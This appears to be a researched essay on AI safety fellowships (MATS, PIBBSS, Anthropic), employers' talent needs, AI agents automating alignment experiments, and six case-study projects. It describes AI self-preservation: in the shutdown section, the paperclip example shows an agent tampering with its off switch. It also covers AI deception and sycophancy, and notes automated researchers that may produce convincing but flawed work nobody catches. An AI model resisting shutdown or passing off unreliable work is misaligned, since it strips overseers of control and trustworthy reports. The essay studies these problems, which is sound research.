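In a late 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents were probably more successful than average. In every cohort that MATS analysed, at least 83% of them worked at AI safety organisations, while only 75% of all alumni work anywhere in the field. MATS warns that the survey attracts engaged alumni and that their opinions of the programme's effect are subjective.

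Several of these benefits have little to do with who chose the question. A reference from a known alignment researcher is especially valuable. Employers told MATS in its late 2025 interviews that they give more weight to having worked with someone, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, than to credentials, job interviews or even publications. Fellows who work without an established mentor may do equally good research and still find it harder to get a job. A programme that gives fellows more freedom would need another way for established researchers to get to know their work.

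#### Fellows at Anthropic

The Anthropic Fellows Program, where mentors also pitch the projects, has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from the fellowship and over 35% have joined the company full-time. In an earlier job notice for cohorts starting from July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows produced papers. The two figures may differ because recent fellows haven't had time to publish, or because the higher figure includes papers that were finished but not published.

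Anthropic has also used some of its fellows' work. One fellow developed a way to use only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), and this became a key part of the company's safeguards. A mentor inside the company is well placed to suggest such a question because the mentor knows which answers the company needs, which an outsider would have trouble guessing.

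The notice offered $3,850 a week in the United States, more than four times the PIBBSS stipend in London. For this money, Anthropic gets useful research and a long time to assess possible employees, so it's not surprising that it later hires many of the fellows who worked on its questions. The hiring rate is good evidence that fellows learned to do work Anthropic wants, but it is little help in judging whether alignment needed more of that work than of something else.

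### What employers asked for

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, to find out what sort of people AI safety organisations needed. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, divides researchers into three loose types:

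- Connectors link theory to current experiments and sometimes start new research directions. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are among the examples.
- Iterators advance existing directions by running many experiments and learning quickly from each. Ethan Perez is the main example.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

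Employers mostly wanted iterators. The safety teams at leading AI companies needed people to run a backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers even more, because their founders could no longer manage everybody. Small organisations had little use for another connector, since most existed to pursue one connector's vision. According to one of the report's authors, many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two connectors.

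Funders of independent researchers took a similar view. They had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Academics valued connectors more than the companies did, especially those who could relate today's language models to older ideas in AI.

MATS decided to choose more iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It also concluded that connectors need a long time and many conversations with people in the field, and that judging them by their early output would hold them back. This is a reason to give fellows who bring their own questions both time and people to discuss those questions with.

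The report's main weakness is that it relies on employers, who know what their own teams can use but not necessarily what the field lacks. A reader commented that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Organisations that would pursue an entirely different approach can't ask for staff if nobody has founded them yet. The report deliberately said little about the people needed to start new organisations, and it left out most theoretical work with no foundation in experiments because there were few jobs in it. A philosopher hoping to work on agent foundations could learn from the report that jobs were scarce, but not whether the research was worth doing.

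Another reader suspected that a hundred people working on interpretability would already have taken most of the easy problems. The author who replied thought each of the interviewees' varied agendas could absorb more than a hundred iterators, given enough managers. But the same author expected five iterators, an amplifier and a connector to achieve more together than 30 iterators. On that view, hiring only iterators would be a mistake even though they are in short supply.

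#### What had changed by late 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, in the 23 interviews that also pointed to a shortage of senior supervisors. Employers still preferred iterators for their open jobs, but most of the technical organisations now expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent direction. Organisations also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to recognise a promising direction and decide what to do first.

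The two studies are only roughly comparable, since it isn't clear how many people took part in both. The definition of a connector also changed, from someone who linked theory and experiment in 2024 to someone who creates entirely new research paradigms in 2025. Employers may expect to value such people without intending to hire many of them. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the second study's author said MATS hadn't formally checked. The author's impression was that companies still wanted iterators but were starting to look for a mixture of the two types, or at least for iterators with extremely good taste.

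Employers also complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Steering makes this harder, because a mentor's well-chosen question can make both kinds of fellow look equally capable. A programme could learn more by letting fellows choose the follow-up question. The MATS extension gives some fellows a chance to do this, but only after the main programme has ended.

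### Why the head of MATS gave money to PIBBSS

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 through Manifund, a platform where selected individuals decide who receives grants. He explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a short, candid assessment of both programmes.

Kidd thought MATS was far from ideal for training connectors. It lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, whereas connectors would ideally have 12 to 24 months. It chose participants to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas, and it mostly taught research and engineering skills, with less attention to finding gaps or moving ideas between disciplines. He therefore saw value in another programme that would take bigger risks and help connectors develop.

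If there were only one programme, Kidd would have preferred the mixture at MATS, where about half of the technical research was basic and half applied, to PIBBSS's portfolio. But MATS and the AI companies already supported a lot of work likely to pay off, so he thought the next grant would do more good if it went to neglected basic research, even if much of that came to nothing. Large funders had also been moving towards applied work. Although he was funding speculative basic research, Kidd said he didn't know how to evaluate it and preferred to defer to experts. He had some evidence from PIBBSS's record with academics from outside computer science, and he named three of their projects as highlights.

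The PIBBSS fellowship lasts three months, so it is also much too short to train a connector by Kidd's standard, although PIBBSS had started a separate affiliate programme for longer projects in January 2024. MATS has since become longer, and a fellow who takes the extension can now stay for nine to 15 months, the upper end of which falls within Kidd's ideal range. The main remaining difference between the two programmes is whom they select, and MATS still selects people to fit its mentors.

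#### Was PIBBSS becoming more like MATS?

Kidd's main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving away from high-risk basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He wrote that this might attract more funding but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas".

PIBBSS's own account of 2024 partly supports him, since it describes a shift towards current machine-learning systems. The organisation planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for the following year. By a rough count, six of the 12 projects it listed were about language models or ways of interpreting them, but only one of the six was centrally about a standard interpretability tool. Another applied research on how cooperation evolves in human cultures to groups of language models, an idea few interpretability researchers would have had. Researchers can therefore study the same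 systems as everyone else and still ask questions that come from outside the field.

Several people from PIBBSS replied to Kidd, including Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and had led it until that June. She confirmed that its priorities had changed, and said this was partly because she wasn't entirely happy with the research from its first two years. She had seen intriguing theoretical ideas that never led to anything useful, because the people working on them had no way to check against the world whether they were making progress. She wanted about 10% to 15% of a cohort to be people or projects in experimental machine learning, and would start to worry above 20%. Whether the 2024 cohort exceeded 20% depends on whether a neuroscientist who studies a language model counts as a neuroscientist or as a machine-learning researcher.

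Lucas Teixeira, the research director, also favoured quick feedback from current systems, but didn't want his own taste to limit the whole fellowship. Adam Scholl, a reader, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from present-day systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira said it would have. He thought Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a good deal from the industrial technology of their time, and pointed out that the fellowship, unlike the affiliate programme, was designed for variety. He added that mentors made the final admission decisions, so the fellowship's selection process is closer to that of MATS than Kidd suggested.

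The organisation has moved further towards interpretability since then. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* announced a research division, with several leaders drawn from PrincInt's affiliates, that uses statistical physics to study how networks learn and represent things. Kidd might or might not count this as mainstream interpretability, given its unusual starting point. The fellowship still recruits broadly, and for summer 2026 it invited evolutionary biologists and political theorists to apply. The shift is therefore clearer in PrincInt's own research than in its recruitment.

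### When AI agents do the iterating

Employers' expectation that AI would take over iterative work already looks reasonable for some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and started again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

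For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

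Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Even so, running experiments and revising ideas is an iterator's job, and the agents did it quickly and cheaply.

The same study also tested steering. In 30 runs the agents had to start from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. In an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found by contrast that nine agents progressed faster and further when each began with a different, loosely described direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas prepared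 in advance worked much worse than loose directions. This doesn't show that mentors should give each fellow a broad area and leave the rest open, because a biologist with one summer has much less room to recover from a bad idea than an agent that can abandon it after half an hour.

Agents can also produce unconventional ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used versions of one published technique. But when Chen and colleagues told an AI judge to reject proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. On sycophancy, the more novel method did worse in a separate audit, but a similar change produced a much better method for power-seeking. If agents can supply unusual methods on request, an outsider's advantage more likely lies in noticing a problem that nobody has given them.

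#### Does this make new questions more valuable?

Wen and colleagues come closest to arguing that it does. They reason that people who work on clearly defined problems have less time left for "riskier bets that most need human judgment", so handing the clearly defined work to agents frees people for those bets. They don't mention fellowships or say who should choose the bets, so extending their argument to fellow-led programmes is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If agents will soon clear most of a mentor's backlog, a fellow who takes a project from it adds less. As in the earlier worked example, fellow-led projects could then succeed less often and still be the better choice.

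The same authors, however, expect the main bottleneck to become the design of evaluations, the tests that tell agents whether they are succeeding. They also doubt whether research taste matters much if agents can try many things. On this view, a fellow's question is most useful once someone has turned it into a test. The geneticist who wonders about unwanted traits, for example, could spend the summer building a reliable measure of them, and agents could then look for ways to reduce them. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A mentor who knows how to build evaluations would help greatly with such a project, even if the question came from the fellow.

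Much alignment work is hard to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some important research tasks are too fuzzy to supervise well. AI agents could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people notice, and a developer might wrongly believe that a system was aligned. Kidd had supported PIBBSS partly in case the plan to use AI for alignment research failed, and it seems most likely to fail on these tasks. One of his commenters, who was sceptical of agent foundations, thought the most persuasive reason to study it was that people might need it to oversee alignment work done by AI. Fellows from philosophy or mathematics might contribute to that, but the senior researchers best able to check their work would also be checking the agents'.

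## Six projects followed from question to result

Cohort averages don't show how any one question came about, so this section follows six projects from start to finish. They draw on physics, mathematics, law, philosophy, biomedical research and the study of ants. Ryan Kidd praised some of them when he funded PIBBSS.

### Belief states, from physics

Adam Shai was finishing a postdoc in neuroscience, training rats on simple tasks, when ChatGPT came out and made him rethink what intelligence requires. Years earlier he had come across computational mechanics, a branch of physics about the limits of prediction, but had never found a useful way to apply it. Paul Riechers had a doctorate in the subject and knew little about the inside of language models. In a 2024 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 36), both traced their collaboration to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had taken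 part in Refine.

Both men at first told him the idea wouldn't work. Computational mechanics describes systems that change step by step, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed series of layers without looping back. Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, and Riechers came to see that a model's internal state does change step by step as the model reads further into a text. Riechers says Gietelink Oldenziel never quite explained why this mattered, so he worked it out himself. Shai then taught Riechers how transformers work. Gietelink Oldenziel, who already worked in alignment, had suggested applying the physics theory to AI, but it took months of conversation to find a question they could test.

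*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a simple machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point doesn't know which of the three steps comes next, but can work out the probability of each from the digits seen so far.

| Digits seen | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
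|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three middle columns show the observer's belief state. After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for later digits. After "0, 1", the observer knows that a random digit comes next and a 0 follows it. A network that stored only its prediction for the next digit would lose information it needs to predict the digit after that.

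The rule for updating the belief is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). The list η holds the current probabilities, and the table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities that each hidden step prints the digit x and leads to each possible next step. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities total one.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For Mess3, a machine with three hidden states that prints three letters, the theory predicts that the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and his co-authors trained a small transformer on strings from Mess3. They looked for a plane in its 64-dimensional internal state that matched the predicted beliefs, and found the fractal there.

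This kind of search can produce a pattern that isn't in the network, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the slice to 20% of the inputs, the other 80% still showed the pattern. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

They also used a machine that prints two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit, which let them test whether the network was representing only that prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in the next prediction much less closely (0.31). In this case they found the pattern only by combining all the network's layers.

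The machines in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A full belief state for ordinary language would need more dimensions than the network has, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. The experiments also showed that the network contained the beliefs, but not how it updated them.

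#### What others did with it

Riechers gave up a job in Spain that would have led to tenure and founded a research organisation, Simplex, with Shai. He told Astera, the institute that funds Simplex, that computational mechanics is the study of which features of the past help predict the future.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes up the objection that Riechers and Shai first raised. Beliefs change one step at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier in the text, combines many positions at once. The theory predicts a distorted version of the triangle pattern partway through the network. Simplex (2025) said in a progress report that the prediction worked well, though not perfectly.

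The same progress report applies the theory to how a model adapts to its prompt. Suppose a model was trained on flips of 29 coins whose chances of heads run evenly from 1/30 to 29/30, and is then given flips of a fair coin without being told which coin it is. After a single head, an ideal observer puts the chance of another head at about 66%, so its predictions are briefly worse than they were before the first flip. Simplex found that the predictions of small transformers also get worse temporarily, and that the effect is larger when the transformers were trained on more coins.

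In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five such machines at once and merged their outputs into one stream of symbols. Tracking all the combinations would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each machine separately takes only 10. The transformer used about 10, although nothing in the data indicated that there were five machines. Even when the machines weren't fully independent, it first learned the smaller, separate representation and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

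*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) also tested the idea, on text that looks more like English. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary documents while secretly nudging it in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea trained a smaller model on 400,000 of these documents and could read the active direction from its internal state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. The figure was 52% for a model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, so most of this success didn't depend on learning the ring. But only the first model had arranged the eight directions in the right circular order, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

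*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used text with nothing planted in it, which makes the results harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that rewrites a network's internal state as a combination of a few active "features" from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Levinson grouped related features in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape. In five of these groups, on at least one of two tests, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did.

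Levinson made three comparison groups by grouping features at random, and none passed either test. This is weak evidence, because if real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. In the most promising group, the corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, and Levinson could sometimes push the model's writing from one corner towards another. That group scored 0.419 on the steering test, while one of the random groups scored 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

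*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight directions alone are often inadequate for describing a model's concepts, and recommends that attempts to change a model's beliefs follow the curved shape of those beliefs. If this holds for language models in general, the flat slice that worked well for Mess3 may be a poor guide to larger systems.

By 2026, people outside Simplex were testing the idea, though one of them, Levinson, had a scholarship and computing resources from Simplex. None of these studies uses belief states to make a deployed system safer. Shai and Riechers have become mentors, and MATS lists a stream under their names. A biologist who joined that stream would be working on an agenda that the two began as outsiders in 2023.

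### Features that switch on together

Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, worked on sparse autoencoders as a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. People who use these autoencoders often study their features one at a time, which makes most sense if the features are independent. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of tokens, both will be active on about 100 tokens in every million. If the count is 5,000 instead, the two features are probably responding to something in common.

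According to PIBBSS, Clarke found that the features were not independent and that their joint appearances had a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which a few cases are far more extreme than the rest. This matters for interpretation because a group of features may represent something that none of them represents alone. Levinson's triangles may be an example, since several features might cover different parts of a single belief.

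PIBBSS doesn't name Clarke's mentor or say who proposed the question, so the mentor's role is uncertain. The subject almost certainly came from within interpretability, because a biomedical researcher would otherwise have little reason to study the inside of a language model. Clarke seems to have brought research habits from his home discipline more than a theory. PIBBSS credited him with methodological rigour, and biologists routinely check whether seemingly separate things, such as the activity of two genes, tend to occur together.

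Clarke was preparing the results for publication when PIBBSS reported on the project. PIBBSS judged that his move into AI safety had high counterfactual value. This judgement about his career doesn't show how many interpretability researchers have changed their methods because of the result.

### Singular learning theory and the money behind it

Traditional statistics usually assumes that a model has one best setting of its parameters and that any small change to it worsens the fit. This assumption fails for neural networks because many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, describes learning in such models.

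A small example shows why it makes a difference. Two models each have two weights, a and b, that can each range from −1 to 1. The first has an error of a² + b², which is zero only when both weights are zero. The second has an error of (ab)², which is zero when either weight is zero, so the settings with zero error form a cross. If someone picks weights at random, the first model's error is below 0.0001 about 0.008% of the time, and the second model's about 5.6% of the time. Settings with error below 0.0001 therefore take up about 700 times as much area in the second model, although both models have two weights.

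Watanabe's formula measures this effect for a Bayesian learner, one that considers every setting and weights it by how well it explains the data. The learner favours solutions with a low "free energy", which for n examples is approximately

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

L is the average error at the best setting, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. m describes how the perfect settings meet. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of weights, so it is 1 in the first example, but it is only ½ in the second. When the number of training examples, n, is small, the learner can choose a simple solution with a larger error because the λ term counts for more. As n grows, the error matters more, and the learner may switch to a more complicated solution.

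Alignment researchers want to use this to predict what a network learns from its training data, including when two networks that do equally well in training will behave differently elsewhere. But developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't evaluate every possible setting of the weights. It repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small samples of data.

Guillaume Corlouer examined this gap as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, using models with only one or two parameters. According to the abstract that Nora and Dusan quote, the simulations matched the theory when gradient descent moved from an ordinary region into a singular one, such as the centre of the cross. They seemed to conflict with it when descent got stuck in a singular region. The question was useful for alignment because a theory of ideal learners might not describe real ones well.

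Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the theory itself the following year. He derived further terms in Watanabe's formula, including the constant, and extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The prior is a standard choice of starting probabilities that doesn't depend on how a statistician labels the parameters. PIBBSS said he had moved into an agenda that suited his interests and expertise, and that this might not have happened without the fellowship. The agenda already existed, and Liokumovich contributed mathematics that few people in alignment could have done.

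#### Timaeus and its funding

Timaeus is the organisation most closely associated with that agenda. Its head of research, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment, and worked on this with colleagues there, including Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden. Gietelink Oldenziel was also connected with the project, and listed Timaeus as one of his affiliations on the first belief-state paper. It isn't clear which of them first proposed the question.

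Timaeus got its first money in August 2023, when Kidd, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, who choose grants for Manifund, gave it a total of $143,000. Kidd later used the same platform to support PIBBSS. When Manifund announced its 2025 programme, it said that early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus raise more from another funder. Timaeus raised $599,700 in total in 2023. According to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, it received two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

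In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute founded Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Manifund calls this a merger. Four of the seven founding team members came from Timaeus. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers partly to a method of proof in logic and partly to the resolution of singularities, a way of rewriting a shape such as the cross above to make it easier to analyse.

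Coefficient Giving then awarded the new organisation up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund believes this is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that this early grant was an exceptional investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on such grants overall. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million, the return is 36 times, or about $5.15 million, just short of that total. The 20% is also a guess, and Manifund was raising money for its next round of grants when it publicised the figure.

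The grants show that funders took the agenda seriously, but not that singular learning theory is correct or will make AI safer. Resolution plans a broad portfolio of alignment research, much of it with AI assistance, and Coefficient Giving may have been paying mainly for that or for Geoffrey Irving's record as chief scientist at the UK institute. Coefficient Giving made its decision within six weeks of the first conversation. The successive grants are also not independent endorsements if one funder's public comments helped persuade the next.

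### Making developers pay for near misses

Most of the 2023 PIBBSS fellows studied intelligent behaviour in natural systems, such as brains and evolving populations, rather than in social ones. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, instead asked how tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others cause them, could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Liability normally makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they do. This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it would be unwilling to spend much more than that on prevention. Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because no insurer could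 pay $10 trillion either.

Weil's framework combines strict liability with punitive damages. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. A court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system caused a smaller accident that showed a risk of catastrophe. The developer could then be made to pay for the catastrophe before it happens.

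Suppose the developer in the same example also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident of the relevant kind. To cover the missing $990 million a year, a court would have to add $9.9 billion to the bill for each smaller accident. If the true chance of disaster were 0.001%, the right amount would be $990 million. The proposal therefore depends on courts estimating a probability that experts dispute, and on smaller accidents happening before the worst one so that courts can learn from them.

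The project took nearly all of its method from tort law, since lawyers and economists have long studied how damages affect precautions, and took from alignment the premise that advanced AI could cause harm too large to compensate. Nora and Dusan don't say who proposed the question or whether Weil had a mentor. A mentor who worked on neural networks could have explained why such a disaster might happen but probably couldn't have improved the legal argument much.

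Nora and Dusan listed the paper as published and counted Weil's move into AI safety among the highlights of the summer. Lawyers can criticise the published argument in their own terms, but we can't tell from this whether any court or legislature has used it.

### Decision theory and the off switch

Elliott Thornley's research on shutdown is clearly linked to the CAIS philosophy fellowship. CAIS lists his draft *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* in the fellowship's news for October 2023, about eleven weeks after the programme was due to end.

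The shutdown problem is that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Designers could give it a desire to be shut down, but then it might misbehave so that someone shuts it down. They want a system that leaves the off switch alone and still does its job well. Thornley's theorems make the difficulty precise by showing that agents that satisfy some reasonable-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

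One of those conditions is that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them in the ordinary sense. Thornley's proposed solution is to drop this condition. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but not between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times.

For example, an agent that makes paperclips might have a 50% chance of being switched off at noon, after making 10, and otherwise run until evening and make 20. It can give up one paperclip to tamper with the switch, which cuts the chance of a noon shutdown to 1%. An agent that simply wants more paperclips will tamper, because it expects 18.9 if it does and 15 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent instead compares the two choices separately for each shutdown time.

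| Shutdown time | Paperclips if it leaves the switch alone | Paperclips if it tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 10 | 9 |
| Evening | 20 | 19 |

The agent leaves the switch alone because doing so is better in both rows. For the same reason, it would not give anything up to bring its shutdown forward.

Thornley's earlier post on coherence theorems addresses a standard objection to agents like this one. Many alignment researchers believed mathematical theorems showed that any sufficiently capable agent must rank all outcomes, since otherwise others could exploit it through a series of bad trades. Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. If that is right, a capable agent could at least have the unusual preferences in the proposal. The argument does not establish whether developers can train a large model to have such preferences and keep them. Thornley has since worked with others on training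 simple agents this way.

Thornley worked on an existing alignment question, the shutdown problem, which researchers in the field had discussed for years. CAIS also lists two 2023 drafts by Simon Goldstein on closely related subjects, *Shutdown-Seeking AI* and *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*. Thornley drew on philosophy for the formal account of preferences and the habit of checking exactly what a theorem proves. No public record shows that a specialist mentor helped to choose the topic, though the fellowship's reading and guest speakers would have made it familiar. The clearest example of the work being used by 2026 is Thornley's own later research, which is weaker evidence than adoption by a developer would be.

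### Army ants and groups of language models

Matthew Lutz had studied the collective behaviour of army ants. Each ant has a tiny brain and no plan of the raid, yet a colony can sweep through a forest and build bridges out of its members' bodies. As a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, Lutz asked whether groups of language models might also do things that no single model could. His project was titled *How not to evolve a predatory AI superorganism? Look to the ants*.

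Developers usually test models one at a time, which is a safety concern. Ten copies of a model might each pass a test and still behave dangerously together, just as nobody could discover an ant bridge by examining one ant. Lutz planned to look for unexpected abilities in groups of models and compare the groups with single, more powerful models. This comparison is sensible because a group that only matches a stronger model raises few new questions about groups.

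The analogy also has weaknesses. Ants respond to touch and chemical trails, while language models exchange sentences and can describe a plan to one another. Natural selection has acted on ant colonies for millions of years, but nobody had selected groups of language models for working together. Lutz could draw hypotheses from knowledge of ants, but only experiments on models could test them.

Nora and Dusan say that Lutz ran a range of experiments but don't report the results or name the project's mentor. Lutz described the project as informed by earlier research on ants, so the question probably came from him.

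Other fellows that summer shared Lutz's interest in groups. Sambita Modak used ideas from evolutionary theory to track how traits in text changed as GPT-3 models repeatedly rewrote it. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulation in which agents worked out a community's rules by watching others obey or break them. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier studied the risks of systems that combine several language models, including whether a model can recognise text it wrote itself.

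By 2026 the safety of groups of AI agents was an active research topic. The 2023 projects therefore look well timed, but this doesn't show that they influenced anyone. Companies had begun using teams of agents by then, which would have drawn researchers to the subject even if no biologist had joined a fellowship. The projects may still have been relevant and novel when the fellows chose them. Their counterfactual value depends on whether later researchers learned anything from them, and there is no good evidence on that.

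### Who reshaped the questions

The table compares the projects by where the question came from and what the fellow's own discipline contributed.

| Project | Source of the question | Contribution of the home discipline | Known use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief states | Gietelink Oldenziel suggested the application, and Riechers and Shai made it testable | A theory with exact predictions | Simplex, its funder, and tests by other researchers |
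| Co-occurring features | Unknown, but the subject came from interpretability | Scientific habits | Unclear |
| Singular learning theory | A small group at Timaeus, which later fellows could build on | Theorems about models with many equivalent settings | Timaeus, Resolution and their funders |
| Tort law | Unknown, probably Weil | Almost the whole argument | Published, with adoption unclear |
| Shutdown | Alignment researchers, before the fellowship | A formal account of preferences | Thornley's later research |
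| Groups of models | Probably Lutz | An analogy and a list of things to look for | Unclear |

Weil's project comes closest to succeeding with a question from another discipline and little help from the alignment field. This was possible because Weil had to understand only one claim about AI, that it might cause enormous harm, and could then work entirely within law. Lutz's question also came from the fellow's home discipline, but answering it required experiments on language models, which knowledge of ants could not replace.

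The belief-state project is the best evidence that an insider can help without supplying a project. Shai had known about computational mechanics for years without finding a use for it, and Riechers had dismissed neural networks as unprincipled. Gietelink Oldenziel knew less of the theory than Riechers, and his first argument convinced neither man. He still helped, because he thought computational mechanics and neural networks were connected and kept introducing people who could check whether they were. A conventional mentor with a list of interpretability projects might never have suggested this one, and Riechers, on his own, would apparently have kept believing that his subject had nothing to offer.

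Machine-learning knowledge also mattered. Riechers, who went through MATS in early 2024, said it was valuable to be among people who understood that side of the work, which had not been his strength. Shai spent about six months as a PIBBSS affiliate, longer than the fellowship. Neither went from question to result in a single summer. Liokumovich's summer work on singular learning theory likewise added to work that Timaeus had been doing since 2023.

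In the cases with the most visible uptake, the fellow brought a precise tool from their own discipline, and someone who knew alignment or machine learning helped find a suitable use for it. Thornley's case fits this pattern loosely, because Thornley found the problem in the field's literature and didn't need a collaborator to propose it. These cases are reasons to favour a mentor who can help adapt a question over one who insists on choosing it. But the origin of the question is uncertain in at least three of the six cases, and the accounts of the others come mostly from people describing their own success.

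Survivorship bias is a more serious problem with learning from these examples. People remember the work of Shai and Riechers, singular learning theory, Weil's paper and Thornley's theorems because they succeeded, at least in attracting attention. Failed projects with the same history have left few records. A physicist who heard the same pitch from Gietelink Oldenziel and spent a year on it without results would not have discussed it on a podcast.

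Studying only successes can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4 of 80 outsiders working alone succeed (5%), as do 3 of 20 working with an insider (15%). Someone who studied only the seven successes might conclude that help made no difference, although it tripled the chance of success.

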